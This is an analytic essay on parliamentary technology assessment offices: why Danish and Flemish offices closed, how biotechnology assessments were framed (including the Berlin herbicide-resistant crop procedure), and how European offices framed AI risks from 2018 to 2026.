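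This procedure brings out concerns that specialists overlook. Paul Berckmans, who directed a Flemish research foundation for employers and unions, said that lay people "ask the right questions", even when they cannot answer them. But fourteen people cannot represent a country statistically, and volunteers are likely to care more about public affairs than most people do. The search for agreement can also soften a minority's objections.

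Evidence of influence comes mostly from individual cases. After the first conference, on gene technology in 1987, the Danish parliament kept genetic engineering of animals out of its national biotechnology research programme, as the panel had wanted. In 2002 the Flemish office held Belgium's first consensus conference, on genetically modified food, and the Flemish parliament passed a resolution based largely on its results. Both parliaments were probably receptive already, since Greens or parties sceptical of the technology had helped found both offices. The panels may therefore have strengthened the majority's case without changing its position.

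Laws seldom cite the studies behind them, so a study's influence on legislation is hard to trace. Klüver also argued that a project's success should not be judged only by parliament's use of it. Many of the Board's projects, he said, were meant to let the people involved in an issue learn about it and rethink their positions. This is a reasonable aim for a conference, but it gave members of parliament less reason to defend the Board's budget.

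### Denmark withdraws the money

In 2001 a new right-wing government put the Danish Board on a list of advisory bodies to close. Parliament rescued it but cut its budget substantially. Ten years later a newly elected centre-left government withdrew the Board's funding. In November 2011 the research spokespeople of all the parties agreed to end its annual grant of about 10 million kroner and spend the money on research.

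The Board's grant was only 1% of the billion kroner that the agreement added to research, so closing the Board made little difference to what scientists received. No one had evaluated the Board before the decision. Because a law had established the Board, the government had to consult the public on a bill to abolish it. Of the 111 replies, 100 criticised the decision and one supported it.

The Danish chapter of *TA Practices in Europe*, written mostly by the Board's own staff, including Klüver, gives reasons for the closure besides the budget. Danish politics had hardened into two blocs over the previous decade, and members who no longer looked for common ground had less use for assessments that might help them find it. Committees had asked for far fewer hearings during the last five years. Before the closure, Anders Hoff, an official at the Danish science agency, had suggested another cause,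 that few Danes felt an urgent need to discuss science because they trusted it and had not had a food scandal.

The budget explains the timing, and falling demand explains why so few members objected to the spokespeople's deal. The staff had an interest in blaming the political climate, but they also reported fewer requests for hearings, which meant that the Board was less useful to parliament. As with OTA, budget negotiators could close an office that many other members still supported.

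The Board proposed to become a private foundation, and the minister agreed. The foundation took over the work on 20 June 2012 with a one-off payment of about €1 million. It could no longer be abolished in a budget deal, but it now depended on paid projects and grants, so its clients gained more power over what it studied.

### Flanders closes its institute

The Flemish institute was closer to parliament than the Danish Board was. It had offices in the parliament building, and members from all the parties held half of the 16 seats on its board. Parliament provided nearly all its money, about €1.3 million a year. An independent evaluation after its first five years had been favourable.

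In November 2010 the parliament's governing body set up a group of members to review the institute and two other bodies attached to parliament. The Green representative left in May 2011, complaining that the group was prejudiced and had settled on closure too quickly. On 24 October the governing body decided to close the institute by the end of 2012. The official reason was that a parliament should not pay for research that others could do better. A committee of members and scientists, modelled on the Catalan parliament's, would take over the advisory role.

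Parliament soon abandoned that plan. In July 2012 the Flemish government moved the research and much of the institute's budget to VITO, a technological research organisation that also works for paying customers. Others could do the research, which was the official reason given, but for the time being nobody took over advising parliament.

The Flemish chapter, by two researchers from the University of Liège and a senior project manager at the institute, lists other causes. The 2009 elections had moved parliament to the right and put budget cuts on the agenda, and some politicians still saw the institute as a creation of the Social Democrats and Greens. Party allegiance cannot be the whole explanation, because every party except the Greens approved the closure, including the Social Democrats.

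The institute had also struggled to interest members of parliament in its work. In November 2010, the month the review began, it held a three-day technology festival in the parliament building. About 300 people came to the public day, but fewer than five members attended as visitors on the last two days. The festival did not cause the review, and the source expresses unease about linking the two. It does illustrate how hard it was for one small staff to serve both the public and parliament. Still, six parliamentary resolutions were based on recommendations from the institute's 62 projects over about ten years.

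These two cases suggest that an office's distance from parliament does not explain why it closes, a question Ganzevles and his co-authors did not design their model to answer. The Danish Board, well outside parliament, and the Flemish institute, inside it, lost their funding within about a month of each other. The German office, which takes its topics from the committees that will read the reports, received 67 requests in early 2010 and could meet only about half of them. Steady demand may have protected it, although Germany also had no comparable budget deal.

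The closures also changed EPTA's membership. The Danish Board helped found the network, but EPTA's *members and projects* page now lists the Board's successor as a non-voting associate and lists no Flemish body.

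## 1990 to 2019: Biotechnology disputes and the argument over neutral assessment

In the 1980s and 1990s, governments with access to the same research on genetic engineering regulated it differently. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard University, attributed much of the difference to what each country thought it was judging. Her 1995 chapter *Product, process, or programme* compares the United States, Britain and Germany.

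| Country | What people judged | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The product | Is this plant or food as safe as similar ones already on sale? |
| Britain | The process | Could altering an organism in this way cause harm that ordinary breeding does not? |
| Germany | The programme, meaning the social and economic project that the technique serves | What kind of farming and society will this bring, and who will control it? |

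*In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) describes biotechnology as having one goal across many industries, to improve on natural organisms by engineering them. Regulators nevertheless divided it by type of commercial product and treated it as one more small step in a long history of making nature more productive. American policymakers did this earliest and most openly, and from the 1980s they rejected laws aimed at the engineering process itself.

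Some of the reasons for choosing a frame had little to do with science. Bernhard Gill, a German sociologist, gives two examples in *Wider die technokratische Engführung der Risikodebatte* ("Against the technocratic narrowing of the risk debate", 1996). The European Community's environment directorate wanted to regulate all biological risks but gave way because the agriculture directorate saw this as an intrusion on its territory. In Germany, a parliamentary commission proposed extending the law on epidemics, but the cabinet refused because it did not want the public to associate biotechnology with AIDS. Germany instead passed a separate law on genetic engineering. A separate law made sense only if genetic engineering carried risks of its own, which German experts spent years debating.

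### One crop under three frames

The Belgian company Plant Genetic Systems (PGS) engineered oilseed rape to survive glufosinate, a herbicide that kills almost any plant, so that farmers could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds.

In the United States, the Department of Agriculture asked whether such a plant could become a pest, and the FDA asked whether food made from it was safe. The Environmental Protection Agency dealt with the herbicide separately. In 1999 the Department of Agriculture stopped regulating a later version of the PGS crop.

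Britain required a special review of the crop because of how PGS had made it. PGS applied through the British authorities for approval across the European Union, and in February 1996 the European Commission allowed farmers to grow the crop for seed but not for food or animal feed. British officials assessed whether the plant or its genes would spread. They regarded weeds that acquired herbicide resistance as a problem for farmers to manage, not as environmental harm. Other governments wanted the review to cover changes in herbicide use. Gill writes that the international dispute was about the environmental effects of farming practice, which the plant's genes only weakly determine.

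In Germany, the chemical company Hoechst planned to plant a similar oilseed rape in Bavaria in 1993, but the federal health office sent back its application as incomplete. Critics asked why a continent with farm surpluses needed more intensive weed control, and whether farmers would come to depend even more on chemical companies. German law did not let officials refuse a crop on such grounds, so opponents had to recast their objections as claims about physical risk.

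A comparison of three countries cannot isolate the effect of a frame from other differences between them, such as the strength of the seed industry. But the explanation that Americans were simply more relaxed about biology does not fit well, because they accepted modified crops with little protest but fought for years over cloning and stem cells. *Regulatory diversity*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Jasanoff's later book *Designs on Nature*, attributes the differences to each country's political culture. If that is right, an assessment office cannot expect its own frame to seem natural in another country, or to every party in its own.

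### The Berlin assessment of herbicide-resistant crops

From 1991 to 1993 the Social Science Research Center Berlin brought supporters and opponents together for an assessment of genetically modified herbicide-resistant crops. *Transgenic herbicide-resistant crops* (1997), by the sociologist Wolfgang van den Daele, the geneticist Alfred Pühler and the ecologist Herbert Sukopp, is the organisers' own account. The federal research ministry funded the project to inform the public debate. The organisers left out politicians, trade unions and churches because there were already so many participants.

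| Group | People at the first conference | Fees for reports and comments, in marks |
|---|---|---|
| Research institutions | 20 | 225,000 |
| Environmental, consumer and organic farming groups, and their institutes | 11 | 124,000 |
| Industry | 10 | 33,000 |
| Government agencies | 7 | 23,000 |

The organisers' staff also rated the participants' attitudes. By these measures the Berlin group was balanced at the start, with between 29% and 48% favouring the crops and between 33% and 43% opposing them, depending on who did the rating.

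The first dispute was over which question the assessment should address. The organisers wanted a "technology-induced" assessment, which starts from a new technology and examines its consequences. The environmental groups wanted a "problem-induced" one, which would start from weeds as the problem, compare herbicide-resistant crops with organic farming and other ways of controlling weeds, and consider whether anyone needed the new crops.

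The organisers gave several reasons for refusing. Comparing whole farming systems would have at least doubled the work, since every question about the new crops would have needed a counterpart about organic farming. It would also have turned the assessment into a debate about desirable futures. And because the public criticism was mostly about risk, they argued, an assessment ought to examine whether that criticism was justified. As a concession, they offered an expert report on weed control in organic farming, which the groups accepted for the time being. The steering committee, which included one person each from industry, the regulators and the environmental and consumer groups, approved the programme unanimously and rejected a proposal for a report on the parties' power and interests.

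Of the twenty expert reports, six dealt mainly with the risks of the modified plants and seven with those of the herbicides. This focus put the burden of proof on the critics. The organisers admit that any discussion of risk has a hidden premise in favour of innovation, because a government needs a special reason to ban a technology and an inventor needs none to develop it. Officials cannot ban a crop unless critics show a risk, even if supporters fail to show a benefit. Whether the crops were needed therefore had no legal consequence, and the participants hardly discussed it.

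For decades, breeders had produced new plants with unexpected and sometimes toxic properties, and the public had accepted this. The critics therefore had to show that genetic engineering carried risks that ordinary breeding did not.

One exchange shows how the procedure worked. The Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute in Freiburg, argued that inserting a foreign gene disturbs the neighbouring genes and so makes harmful side effects more likely. Geneticists replied that plants contain "jumping genes", pieces of DNA that naturally move around and cause the same kind of disturbance. The institute answered that inserted genes and jumping genes were not comparable. The staff arranged the debate into 32 numbered claims and replies, and found that only two of the alleged differences mattered.

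The first argument was that a jumping gene can leave again, whereas an inserted gene stays. The geneticists replied that this made jumping genes riskier, because they can cause changes both where they land and where they leave. The second argument was that the plant might control where a jumping gene lands, for which the institute cited a 1991 publication by the geneticist Nina Fedoroff. The geneticists said that she had written only about how often the genes jump. The organisers offered to ask Fedoroff, but the institute did not accept. At the final conference, even the critics who were still present accepted that, as far as anyone knew, the disturbances caused by jumping genes and inserted genes were comparable.

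This was a fair way to settle a factual dispute, and it tested a claim campaigners had used for years. Gill, who was on their side, later agreed that the critics could not show that the technique itself caused harm.

But the answer depended on how narrowly one defined "special risk". Gill points out that genetic engineering lets companies create new traits faster and more cheaply, and combine genes from species that breeders could never cross. Even if the technique is no more dangerous in any single case, wide use of it can therefore bring more harmful surprises. His example is a soybean with an added gene from the Brazil nut, which turned out to carry the nut's allergen. Researchers found it because they already knew that people were allergic to nuts. If the gene had come from an organism that nobody eats, they would not have known what to test for. The organisers mention the same soybean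 and the same limit on testing. They agreed with Gill on the facts, but they were asking about the method, while he was asking about the plants that companies would make with it.

Gill also objects to the choice of comparison. People are used to crop plants and think them fairly harmless, so "no riskier than ordinary breeding" sounds reassuring. If the assessment had been about modified viruses, the same conclusion would have meant that the viruses were no more dangerous than AIDS or the plague.

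The choice of comparison also affected how people judged the benefits. Supporters said the new herbicides would be somewhat better for the environment than the old ones, which was progress compared with existing chemical farming. Critics compared them with organic farming and saw a small improvement to a system they thought was a mistake.

### Why the environmental groups left

In June 1993, at the start of the final conference, the environmental groups declared the procedure a failure and withdrew. They gave four main reasons. Unpaid participation took too much of their time. Companies and scientists taking part had applied to plant modified crops outdoors without telling the other participants. There were too many documents to check in the time available. The groups also doubted that the organisers' staff had summarised the results impartially.

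The organisers accepted parts of this criticism. They called the complaint about the companies serious. A year earlier, most participants had thought that one firm's planned application would endanger the whole procedure, but a veto had blocked any formal decision by the steering committee. The firm agreed to wait until after the final conference, which the organisers then postponed by six months. They also conceded that whoever drafts the conclusions has some power over them, but argued that a meeting of fifty people needed someone to do the drafting and that anyone could have challenged the drafts at the conference. They noted that the environmental groups had also acted unilaterally, by giving the press their own version of the findings before the discussions ended.

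The two sides tried to negotiate. The groups asked for a dissenting opinion to take up about 20% of the final report, and for 50,000 marks to write it. The organisers said the money had run out. Early on, the steering committee had ruled out dissenting opinions that were simply attached to the report, because it thought participants would otherwise restate their positions instead of answering objections.

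Each side thought the other had a motive it did not admit. Van den Daele suggested that the groups found it hard to say in public that criticizing risks, their most successful tactic, had become less effective. According to Gill, van den Daele told the final conference that he considered the groups' fundamental opposition a political catastrophe and had hoped to talk them out of it. Gill's earlier article, *Partizipative Technikfolgenabschätzung* (1993), describes a stack of draft conclusions about 20 centimetres high, some of which arrived at the last minute.

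Neither account comes from a neutral observer. At the first conference, Gill had spoken for the Gene-ethical Network, which left the procedure early. In *The Role of Technology Assessment in the Biotechnology Debate in Germany* (1993), he describes himself as both a social scientist and an activist. The organisers were defending their own project. The evidence fits both explanations, because the groups were losing the factual argument and that argument was about a question they had not wanted to ask. In 1996 Gill doubted that the report would have come out differently if the groups had stayed.

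The withdrawal also shows a limit of balancing participation. The organisers had taken care to balance numbers, money and attitudes, but the participants were mostly natural scientists and engineers. Gill thinks this mix followed almost automatically from the decision to discuss only what could be tested empirically. Economists, lawyers and farmers might have raised other questions, though the organisers had tried and failed to recruit farmers.

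### Millstone's proposal to state the assumptions

Erik Millstone argues in *Technology Assessment Policies* (2010) that policymakers should write such assumptions down before an assessment begins. He reaches this conclusion by comparing models of how experts and politicians should divide the work.

- In the model associated with the sociologist Max Weber, politicians choose the goals and experts find the means. This fails when politicians need experts to tell them which problems exist.
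- In the technocratic model, the facts determine the policy. This fails when the facts are uncertain or the experts disagree.
- In a model that many people drew from a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, scientists first assess the risk and officials then decide what to do about it. This assumes that the scientists can work without making any value judgements.
- In circular models, science, policy and public opinion all influence one another. Millstone accepts that they do, but objects that such a model gives a reformer nowhere to start.

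His own model places the science between two sets of political judgements, and questions can go back from each stage to the one before. The first set consists of three kinds of assumption. Substantive assumptions determine which effects and which evidence count. Procedural assumptions include whether the experts meet in public and whether they report disagreements. Interpretative assumptions set how much evidence is enough to call something safe or dangerous.

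All three kinds were present in Berlin. The decision to start from the technology was substantive, the rule against attaching dissents was procedural, and the decision to put the burden of proof on the critics was interpretative.

By 2007 all the members of the Codex Alimentarius Commission had agreed to follow its 2003 rule on setting such assumptions in advance. But when Millstone and his colleagues then looked at practice in Britain, Germany, the United States, Japan, Argentina and Codex itself, they found that officials everywhere gave their scientific advisers some guidance, but none covered all three kinds of assumption. Scientists made the remaining choices and presented them as science.

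The Berlin case suggests that openness alone will not end a dispute. The participants knew that the assessment started from the technology, and the environmental groups had objected to this at the first conference. Stating the assumption showed them what they disagreed with but gave them no way to change it. Millstone's proposal therefore depends on who sets the assumptions. He assigns this to accountable officials, which for a parliamentary office would mean the committee that commissions a study, including its minority members. Another weakness is that people can only write down the assumptions they notice, and they most easily miss the ones that all parties share.

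### Opening up a choice and closing it down

Andy Stirling, a colleague of Millstone's at the University of Sussex, distinguished two kinds of assessment result in his 2008 article "Opening Up" and "Closing Down". An assessment closes down a choice when it gives decision-makers a single recommendation, which they can cite to justify their decision. It opens up a choice when it shows how the best option changes with the assumptions, so that its advice takes the form "if you care most about this, choose that".

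Stirling's distinction between opening up and closing down a choice applies whether experts or citizens do the judging. A panel of lay citizens that must reach consensus can close down a choice as firmly as an economist who gives a single cost-benefit figure, and an expert who reports results under several sets of assumptions can open it up.

Stirling and Sue Mayer had already tried this on a herbicide-resistant oilseed rape in Britain in the late 1990s. They interviewed twelve people from different sides of the debate. Each person compared several ways of growing rape, including organic and conventional farming and modified crops under different controls. Participants chose their own criteria, gave each option an optimistic and a pessimistic score, and decided how much each criterion should count. The resulting rankings showed where people agreed and which assumptions caused their disagreements.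 This was close to the comparison that the Berlin organisers had refused as too large, though Stirling and Mayer relied on the participants' own judgements and did not commission new expert reports on each option.

Several rankings are hard for a legislature to use because it has to vote. The Danish members of parliament who worked on the energy study asked for one concrete scenario and might have had little use for twelve rankings. A member can also pick only the ranking that suits them. But a single recommendation is just as easy to misuse, since it hides the assumptions that an opponent would want to question.

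OTA's policy options only partly opened up its assessments, because OTA usually compared the options within one definition of the problem. In *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, a 2010 report for the Woodrow Wilson Center, Richard Sclove argued that OTA took advice from organised interests but had no way to hear from ordinary citizens, who might define a problem differently from both industry and campaign groups. He also found its studies weak on ethics and on the broad social effects that arise when several technologies spread together. An office that studies one technology at a time, for a committee responsible for one field, is badly placed to see such effects.

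Sclove wanted a national network of universities, science museums and non-profit groups to combine expert analysis with citizen panels, whether or not Congress reopened OTA. Such a network would have depended less on a single budget vote, but it would also have had weaker ties to legislators, the same problem the Danish and Flemish offices had with their public work. His criticism of OTA's framing is stronger than his remedy, because citizen panels also have organisers, who in Denmark chose the subject and the background reading.

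### The dispute between Delvenne and Grunwald

Pierre Delvenne and Céline Parotte, political scientists at the University of Liège, went further than Millstone or Sclove by urging technology assessors to declare their own politics in *Breaking the myth of neutrality* (2018). Armin Grunwald, the head of the German office, disagreed with Delvenne at a conference in Vienna in June 2018. The two continued the argument in an interview, *Balancing engagement and neutrality in technology assessment* (Grunwald, Delvenne and colleagues, 2019).

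Delvenne and Parotte start from the premise that assessors already hold political values. Assessors prefer wider participation in decisions, and their projects have aims such as healthier ageing and sustainable consumption. One European report on ageing urged policymakers to ensure basic care for everyone. Grunwald accepts that assessors have values and are committed to democracy, but argues that they can still be neutral about particular technologies.

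Delvenne denies that these two levels can be kept apart. Following Jasanoff, he holds that people settle how to describe a technology and how to live with it at the same time, so preferences about society will affect the choice of topics and how assessors define a problem. Grunwald replies with a different idea of neutrality, in which an assessor should not take sides at the start of a study but may favour one option at the end if a fair and inclusive study supports it. He calls this the role of an "honest broker", a term from the political scientist Roger Pielke. Unlike a lobbyist, such an assessor does not know the conclusion beforehand.

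Grunwald defends an honest procedure in his reply, but the Berlin case shows why that is not quite enough. Although the organisers were willing to accept whatever conclusion the argument supported, they had already chosen the question. Delvenne is more convincing on the choice of question, but Grunwald is right that it still matters whether assessors let the evidence change their minds.

Delvenne and Parotte's next premise is that neutrality does not protect an office. They cite the closure of OTA and of the Flemish institute, both of which tried to serve every party. These closures show that neutrality does not guarantee survival, but not that an office with declared politics would have done better. The openly partisan Democratic Study Group and the Danish Board of Technology, which was willing to argue for caution, also lost their public funding. Delvenne and Parotte themselves note that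 it is hard to tell whether the offices that survived did so because they were neutral.

Another premise concerns conflict. Many assessors take their ideal of discussion from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and Delvenne reads him as saying that reasoned debate can in principle resolve disagreement. Delvenne prefers the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who thinks that some conflicts of value are permanent and that democracy should turn enemies into adversaries who accept each other's right to compete. Grunwald answers that this misreads Habermas, who treats full consensus as a guiding ideal that no one expects to reach. Delvenne and Grunwald agree that conflict drives democracy, so this point has little effect on their practical disagreement.

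Delvenne and Parotte conclude from these premises that an office should identify its allies and adversaries, strengthen its allies and weaken its adversaries. They had in mind the far-right and populist parties winning seats in many European parliaments. Delvenne would not serve such politicians in exactly the same way that assessors had served others. Grunwald agrees that assessors must speak up for democracy when it comes under pressure, but thinks including every point of view rules out taking sides on technologies.

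Their conclusion is hard to apply inside a parliament. The German office needs every party's consent to its list of studies, so it could not keep working if it treated one of them as an adversary. Doing so would also confirm the suspicion that its reports served the other parties. A later chapter, *Technology assessment and democratic theories*, is more cautious. In it, Delvenne and Parotte no longer ask assessors to exchange one theory of democracy for the other, and they want offices to defend democracy without giving up the "performance of neutrality" that many offices value. They also report that far-right members had joined the boards of several offices, where these members were a minority and mostly silent about technology.

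Part of the dispute is over what "neutrality" means. Nierling and Torgersen (2019), in *Normativität in der Technikfolgenabschätzung*, draw on Bruce Bimber's history of OTA to describe several approaches the office tried. It first aimed at better policy for the common good, which Republicans saw as favoring the Democrats. It then tried strict neutrality, but its reports were remote from real decisions and it lost influence. It did better when it balanced competing interests and gave each of them something. This kind of balance differs from strict neutrality, and an office can achieve it without pretending to have no values. Nierling and Torgersen also report that the biologist Regine Kollek suggested replacing neutrality with "reflexive" normativity, meaning that assessors keep checking which values guide their choices.

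Rinie van Est, of the Dutch parliamentary office, takes a position between the two men in *Thinking parliamentary technology assessment politically* (2019). He agrees with Delvenne that the work is political. He describes democratic policymaking as a combination of power struggles, scientific problem-solving, and public participation and discussion. Each of these can follow democratic ideals such as truth and political equality, ignore them or undermine them. Van Est thinks political support for any kind of parliamentary assessment is very unlikely where indifference or hostility to these ideals prevails among politicians.

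This lets an office judge politicians by how they use evidence and debate, without needing a list of hostile parties. It can even find common ground with populists who accept democratic rules. But van Est's argument is little help to an office whose parliament has already become hostile, because he thinks such an office will probably not survive.

### Whether one frame can be better than another

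The disputes over biotechnology strongly support the claim that every assessment has a frame. Even the Berlin organisers, who defended a strict separation of facts from values, said that their choice of question had led them to underestimate political issues. The claim that no frame is better than another goes much further, and almost nobody in these disputes made it. Gill thought that a comparison of farming methods would have been a better assessment, and Delvenne thinks that inclusive assessments are better than narrow ones. Both judgements assume that some frames are better than others.

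There are also ways to tell a poor frame from a better one. A frame is poor if its comparison is uninformative, as in Gill's example of a virus that is no worse than the plague, or if it excludes an effect that all sides accept as real and that bears on the decision. People also sometimes learn from experience that a frame left out something important.

Herbicide-resistant crops now provide such experience. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed about twenty years of it. They found no good evidence that foods from modified crops were less safe to eat than others, which is consistent with the Berlin finding on special risks. They also found that weeds resistant to glyphosate, the herbicide that most of these crops tolerate, had become a major problem for farmers. The problem arose because many farmers used the same herbicide year after year. American reviews took one product at a time,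 so they were poorly suited to catching it. The Berlin assessment was narrow, but it did discuss resistant weeds and rules on rotating herbicides, which made its frame better than the American one for deciding how to regulate these crops.

Evidence of this kind can show that a frame is too narrow for a particular decision, but not whether a parliament should ask if society needs a new crop. That depends on how free people think companies should be to sell products nobody has shown to be necessary. Where members disagree about this, an office could assess the same technology both ways and report where the conclusions differ, as Stirling and Mayer did on a small scale.

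## 2018 to 2026: How parliamentary offices framed AI

The arguments over biotechnology were largely about which question an assessment should ask, and parliamentary offices faced that choice again with artificial intelligence. OTA had already faced it in 1985, in a report on federal support for research in information technology. According to the report's opening chapter, *Introduction and Summary*, the House committees on science and on energy and commerce and a subcommittee on telecommunications requested it. They worried that upheaval in the American telephone industry would affect its research, and that foreign governments were funding programmes to challenge American leadership in computing. OTA therefore examined whether the government's research policies were still adequate.

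AI was one of the report's four case studies. In *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development*, OTA warned Congress that people often exaggerated what AI could do. In the 1950s, John von Neumann and Alan Turing had expected computers to match or surpass the human intellect soon. Several waves of optimism followed, each ending when methods that worked on small problems became impossibly slow on realistic ones. OTA called machines that could adapt to conditions their designers had not foreseen "speculative".

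OTA worried mainly about a shortage of researchers. The top universities had about 60 professors in the three branches of AI with the most commercial and military promise, and produced about 30 doctoral graduates a year, half of whom went to industry. The Pentagon planned to spend $600 million over five years on Strategic Computing, a programme to develop unmanned vehicles, automated assistants for combat pilots and systems to help commanders manage battles. This would roughly quadruple federal spending on AI, and OTA expected it to crowd out work with no quick military or commercial value, such as computer-assisted education.

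OTA called the social implications of AI profound. It mentioned the replacement of skilled workers, the risk that systems people relied on would fail, and AI's effect on how people see themselves. But it gave these points a few sentences, and raised them only to explain why researchers might disagree with their sponsors.

Three years later, OTA devoted much of its missile defence report to how battle management software might fail catastrophically. Its staff had already written in 1985, in the same chapter as the AI case study, that no amount of testing could guarantee large software systems to be free of errors. But the committees had asked about research policy in 1985, so OTA treated battle management as a drain on scarce talent, whereas by 1988 the law required it to say whether such a system would work.

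### Existential risk in two pages

The Austrian Parliament received a two-page note titled *Existenzielle Risiken von Künstlicher Intelligenz* ("Existential risks of artificial intelligence") in 2018, well before ChatGPT. A group of Austrian research institutes that monitors new technologies for parliament wrote the note and updated it in November 2022.

The note opens with two AI victories in games. Google's AlphaGo beat a Go champion in 2016, and Libratus beat four of the world's best poker players in 2017. The note then considers what AI systems could become within a few years, what goals they will pursue, and how they will affect people and society. It argues that systems trained by deep learning, a method that passes data through layered artificial neural networks, form their own concepts and models of the world. As data and computing power grow exponentially, such systems could soon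 learn so fast that political control of them would appear impossible. A system whose model of the world differs greatly from ours might also act on strategies we would not expect.

This is a clear statement of the core worry about loss of control. As advice to a legislature, though, the note is thin. The word "existential" appears only in the title. The note does not say that anyone might die, gives no probability, mentions no expert who disagrees and offers no policy options. Its only academic citation is an article on foresight.

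Later notes in the same Austrian Parliament series are longer and begin with different concerns. *Generative Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) opens with the hopes for easier work and the fears for democratic societies that ChatGPT had raised. *KI und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026) is about workers losing skills and young people struggling to enter a career.

### The European network's four topics in 2023

In 2023 EPTA, the network of European offices, devoted its yearly joint report to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. The Catalan parliament's scientific advisory board, which held the network's presidency that year, initiated the report. EPTA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers democracy, health, education and work.

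The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has contributions from fifteen members. Judging by the chapter headings and the summary, five (Greece, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Portugal and the United Kingdom) focused on work, four on democracy and one on education. The other five wrote more generally. No chapter heading mentions safety, security or weapons.

The editors define the problem by six properties of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT. The models produce plausible text that may be false, cannot explain their output, stop learning after training, use a lot of energy, belong to a few companies and create uncertainty about copyright. The editors add that some of the public has mistaken these systems for machines with human-like intelligence.

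The harms they describe are serious and mostly familiar. Large amounts of false content could damage elections, biased models could lead public bodies to discriminate, health systems could expose patients' data, and workers could lose their jobs or have to work much faster. The summary comes closest to discussing deaths in its section on health care, where the stakes are "often life-or-death" for individual patients.

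The idea of machines attacking people appears once, at the start of the section on work. The editors list "imageries of Terminator and SkyNet" with mass unemployment among the most lasting images of AI in the public mind. (SkyNet is the computer network that tries to destroy humanity in the Terminator films.) The editors then examine the fear of unemployment and find it "not wholly unwarranted", but they say nothing more about the films.

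EPTA also sent six questions to members of parliament. The first asked what came to mind when they heard the term "generative artificial intelligence". The others asked about democracy, jobs, the policy areas it would affect, what their parliament had discussed and what knowledge they needed. The editors noticed that members gave balanced answers to the first question but named more risks than benefits when asked about democracy. None of the questions was about accidents, weapons or whether people could keep control of the systems, though members could have raised these under policy areas. Answers about disinformation and jobs partly reflect the questions about democracy and jobs.

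The German office, TAB, asked in its notice of the network's Barcelona conference, *International Conference on opportunities and risks of generative artificial intelligence* (2023), whether generative AI was a promise or a threat to democracies, "or even to human existence". The conference covered the same four topics as the report, and none of its sessions was about human existence.

### Democracy as the yardstick in 2024

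The Norwegian Board of Technology held the EPTA presidency in 2024 and narrowed the subject to AI and democracy. In EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024), nineteen members covered the same three topics: political campaigning and public debate, the use of AI in parliaments and public services, and democratic control of AI. The editors took most of their criteria from a Council of Europe convention on AI, which stresses the integrity of democratic processes, accountability, equality and privacy.

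Disinformation dominates the first topic. The editors had found attempts to influence elections with AI, but no lasting or systematic effect. In April 2024, for example, the Danish People's Party posted a fake video in which the prime minister abolished Christmas and Easter. Members of the network still thought it "premature to conclude" that people had exaggerated the danger, because much AI-generated content circulates in closed chats where nobody can measure it. They also warned that exaggerated talk of disinformation could itself reduce people's trust in information. This is a careful way to treat a harm that has not clearly happened yet.

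The editors also made several points that someone worried about loss of control would start from. They expected AI services to become more autonomous and even self-improving. They wrote that it was uncertain how advanced the systems would become, and that researchers struggled to predict both what the models could do and how they would behave. But they framed this unpredictability as a problem for the public bodies using the models, saying it might prevent them from building services on the technology.

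Both reports use "control" in a particular sense. Under the heading of democratic control, the 2023 editors discuss how public institutions can supervise the few companies that own the leading models. Whether those companies can control their models is a separate question, but the heading can easily lead readers to think it has already been addressed.

### Counting the words

A simple count shows what the two reports emphasize. It covers the preface and executive summary of the 2023 report (pages 7 to 16) and the first seven pages of the 2024 summary for policymakers.

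| Term | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 3 | 15 |
| Bias, biases | 9 | 2 |
| Existential | 0 | 1 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophe, catastrophic | 0 | 0 |
| Weapon, weapons | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 0 |

The single "existential" in 2024 refers to Europe's "existential productivity challenge", a point the editors take from Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness.

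These counts leave out the chapters by individual members, which make up most of both reports, and the part of the 2024 summary on governance, where a mention of extreme risks would be most likely. A count of zero is therefore some evidence of the priorities of the editors who wrote the opening pages, but much weaker evidence of what all the offices thought. Word counts also miss any danger described in other terms. The Austrian note would score only one for "existential", even though the whole note is about losing control.

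### A German study of AI and biological weapons

The German office has since produced a full study of one way AI could contribute to mass death. The Defence Committee initiated the study, according to TAB's announcement of a public discussion in the Bundestag, *Biotechnology and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The work ran from September 2024 to April 2026, according to the entry in EPTA's project database, *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*. The Deutscher Bundestag published the full text, *Biotechnologie und künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), on 10 June.

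According to TAB's activity report for the previous two years (TAB, 2026), the study's guiding question was what security risks arise where biotechnology and AI converge, and how research, regulation and international cooperation could prevent the spread of biological weapons. The subtitle refers to risks posed by research, which places the subject in the tradition of arms control and laboratory security, a natural framing for a defence committee. A study that began with the companies that train AI models might have first examined their safeguards and how outsiders could check them.

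The choice of experts fits that tradition. The office commissioned a report from BOKU University in Vienna and ZNF, a research centre at the University of Hamburg. According to BOKU's *Biotechnology and AI*, the researchers were to compare the production of biological weapons with civilian production, and to examine past cases to see where states and other groups had succeeded or failed. They were also to assess the role of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain through practice and can't get from reading alone. They presented their results in March 2025 after five months of work, according to ZNF's *Biotechnology And Artificial Intelligence*.

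OTA's 1993 projection of deaths from an anthrax release had left out this part of the problem. A chatbot that explains the theory adds little if the main obstacle is practical skill, but it could add a great deal if the main obstacle is missing information. Asking about tacit knowledge therefore lets an office use past cases to study part of an unprecedented danger, as OTA did in its best work on such subjects.

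TAB's English summary, *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*, says that the debate centres on non-state groups and on individuals without specialist knowledge. It says it is "not possible to reliably assess" how the situation might change, and concludes that continuous monitoring is essential. Monitoring is a sensible response if the danger grows gradually and observers can see it growing. It is weaker if a new model brings a sudden jump in ability, or if only the company that built the model has test results. Monitoring is also an option that every party can accept, and TAB needs all parties to approve its reports, but outsiders cannot tell whether this influenced the conclusion.

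The study took about twenty months, which is long for this field. When the Bundestag published it, the outside report on weapons production was more than a year old. That part should go out of date slowly, because the methods for growing and dispersing germs have not changed much, but findings about what AI models can do go out of date much faster. Members of the network had complained about slow studies in 2023, when the Austrian contributors wrote that technology assessment "has to be even faster than before". The German office has responded with shorter studies, which make up nine of the twelve it will begin under its latest programme.

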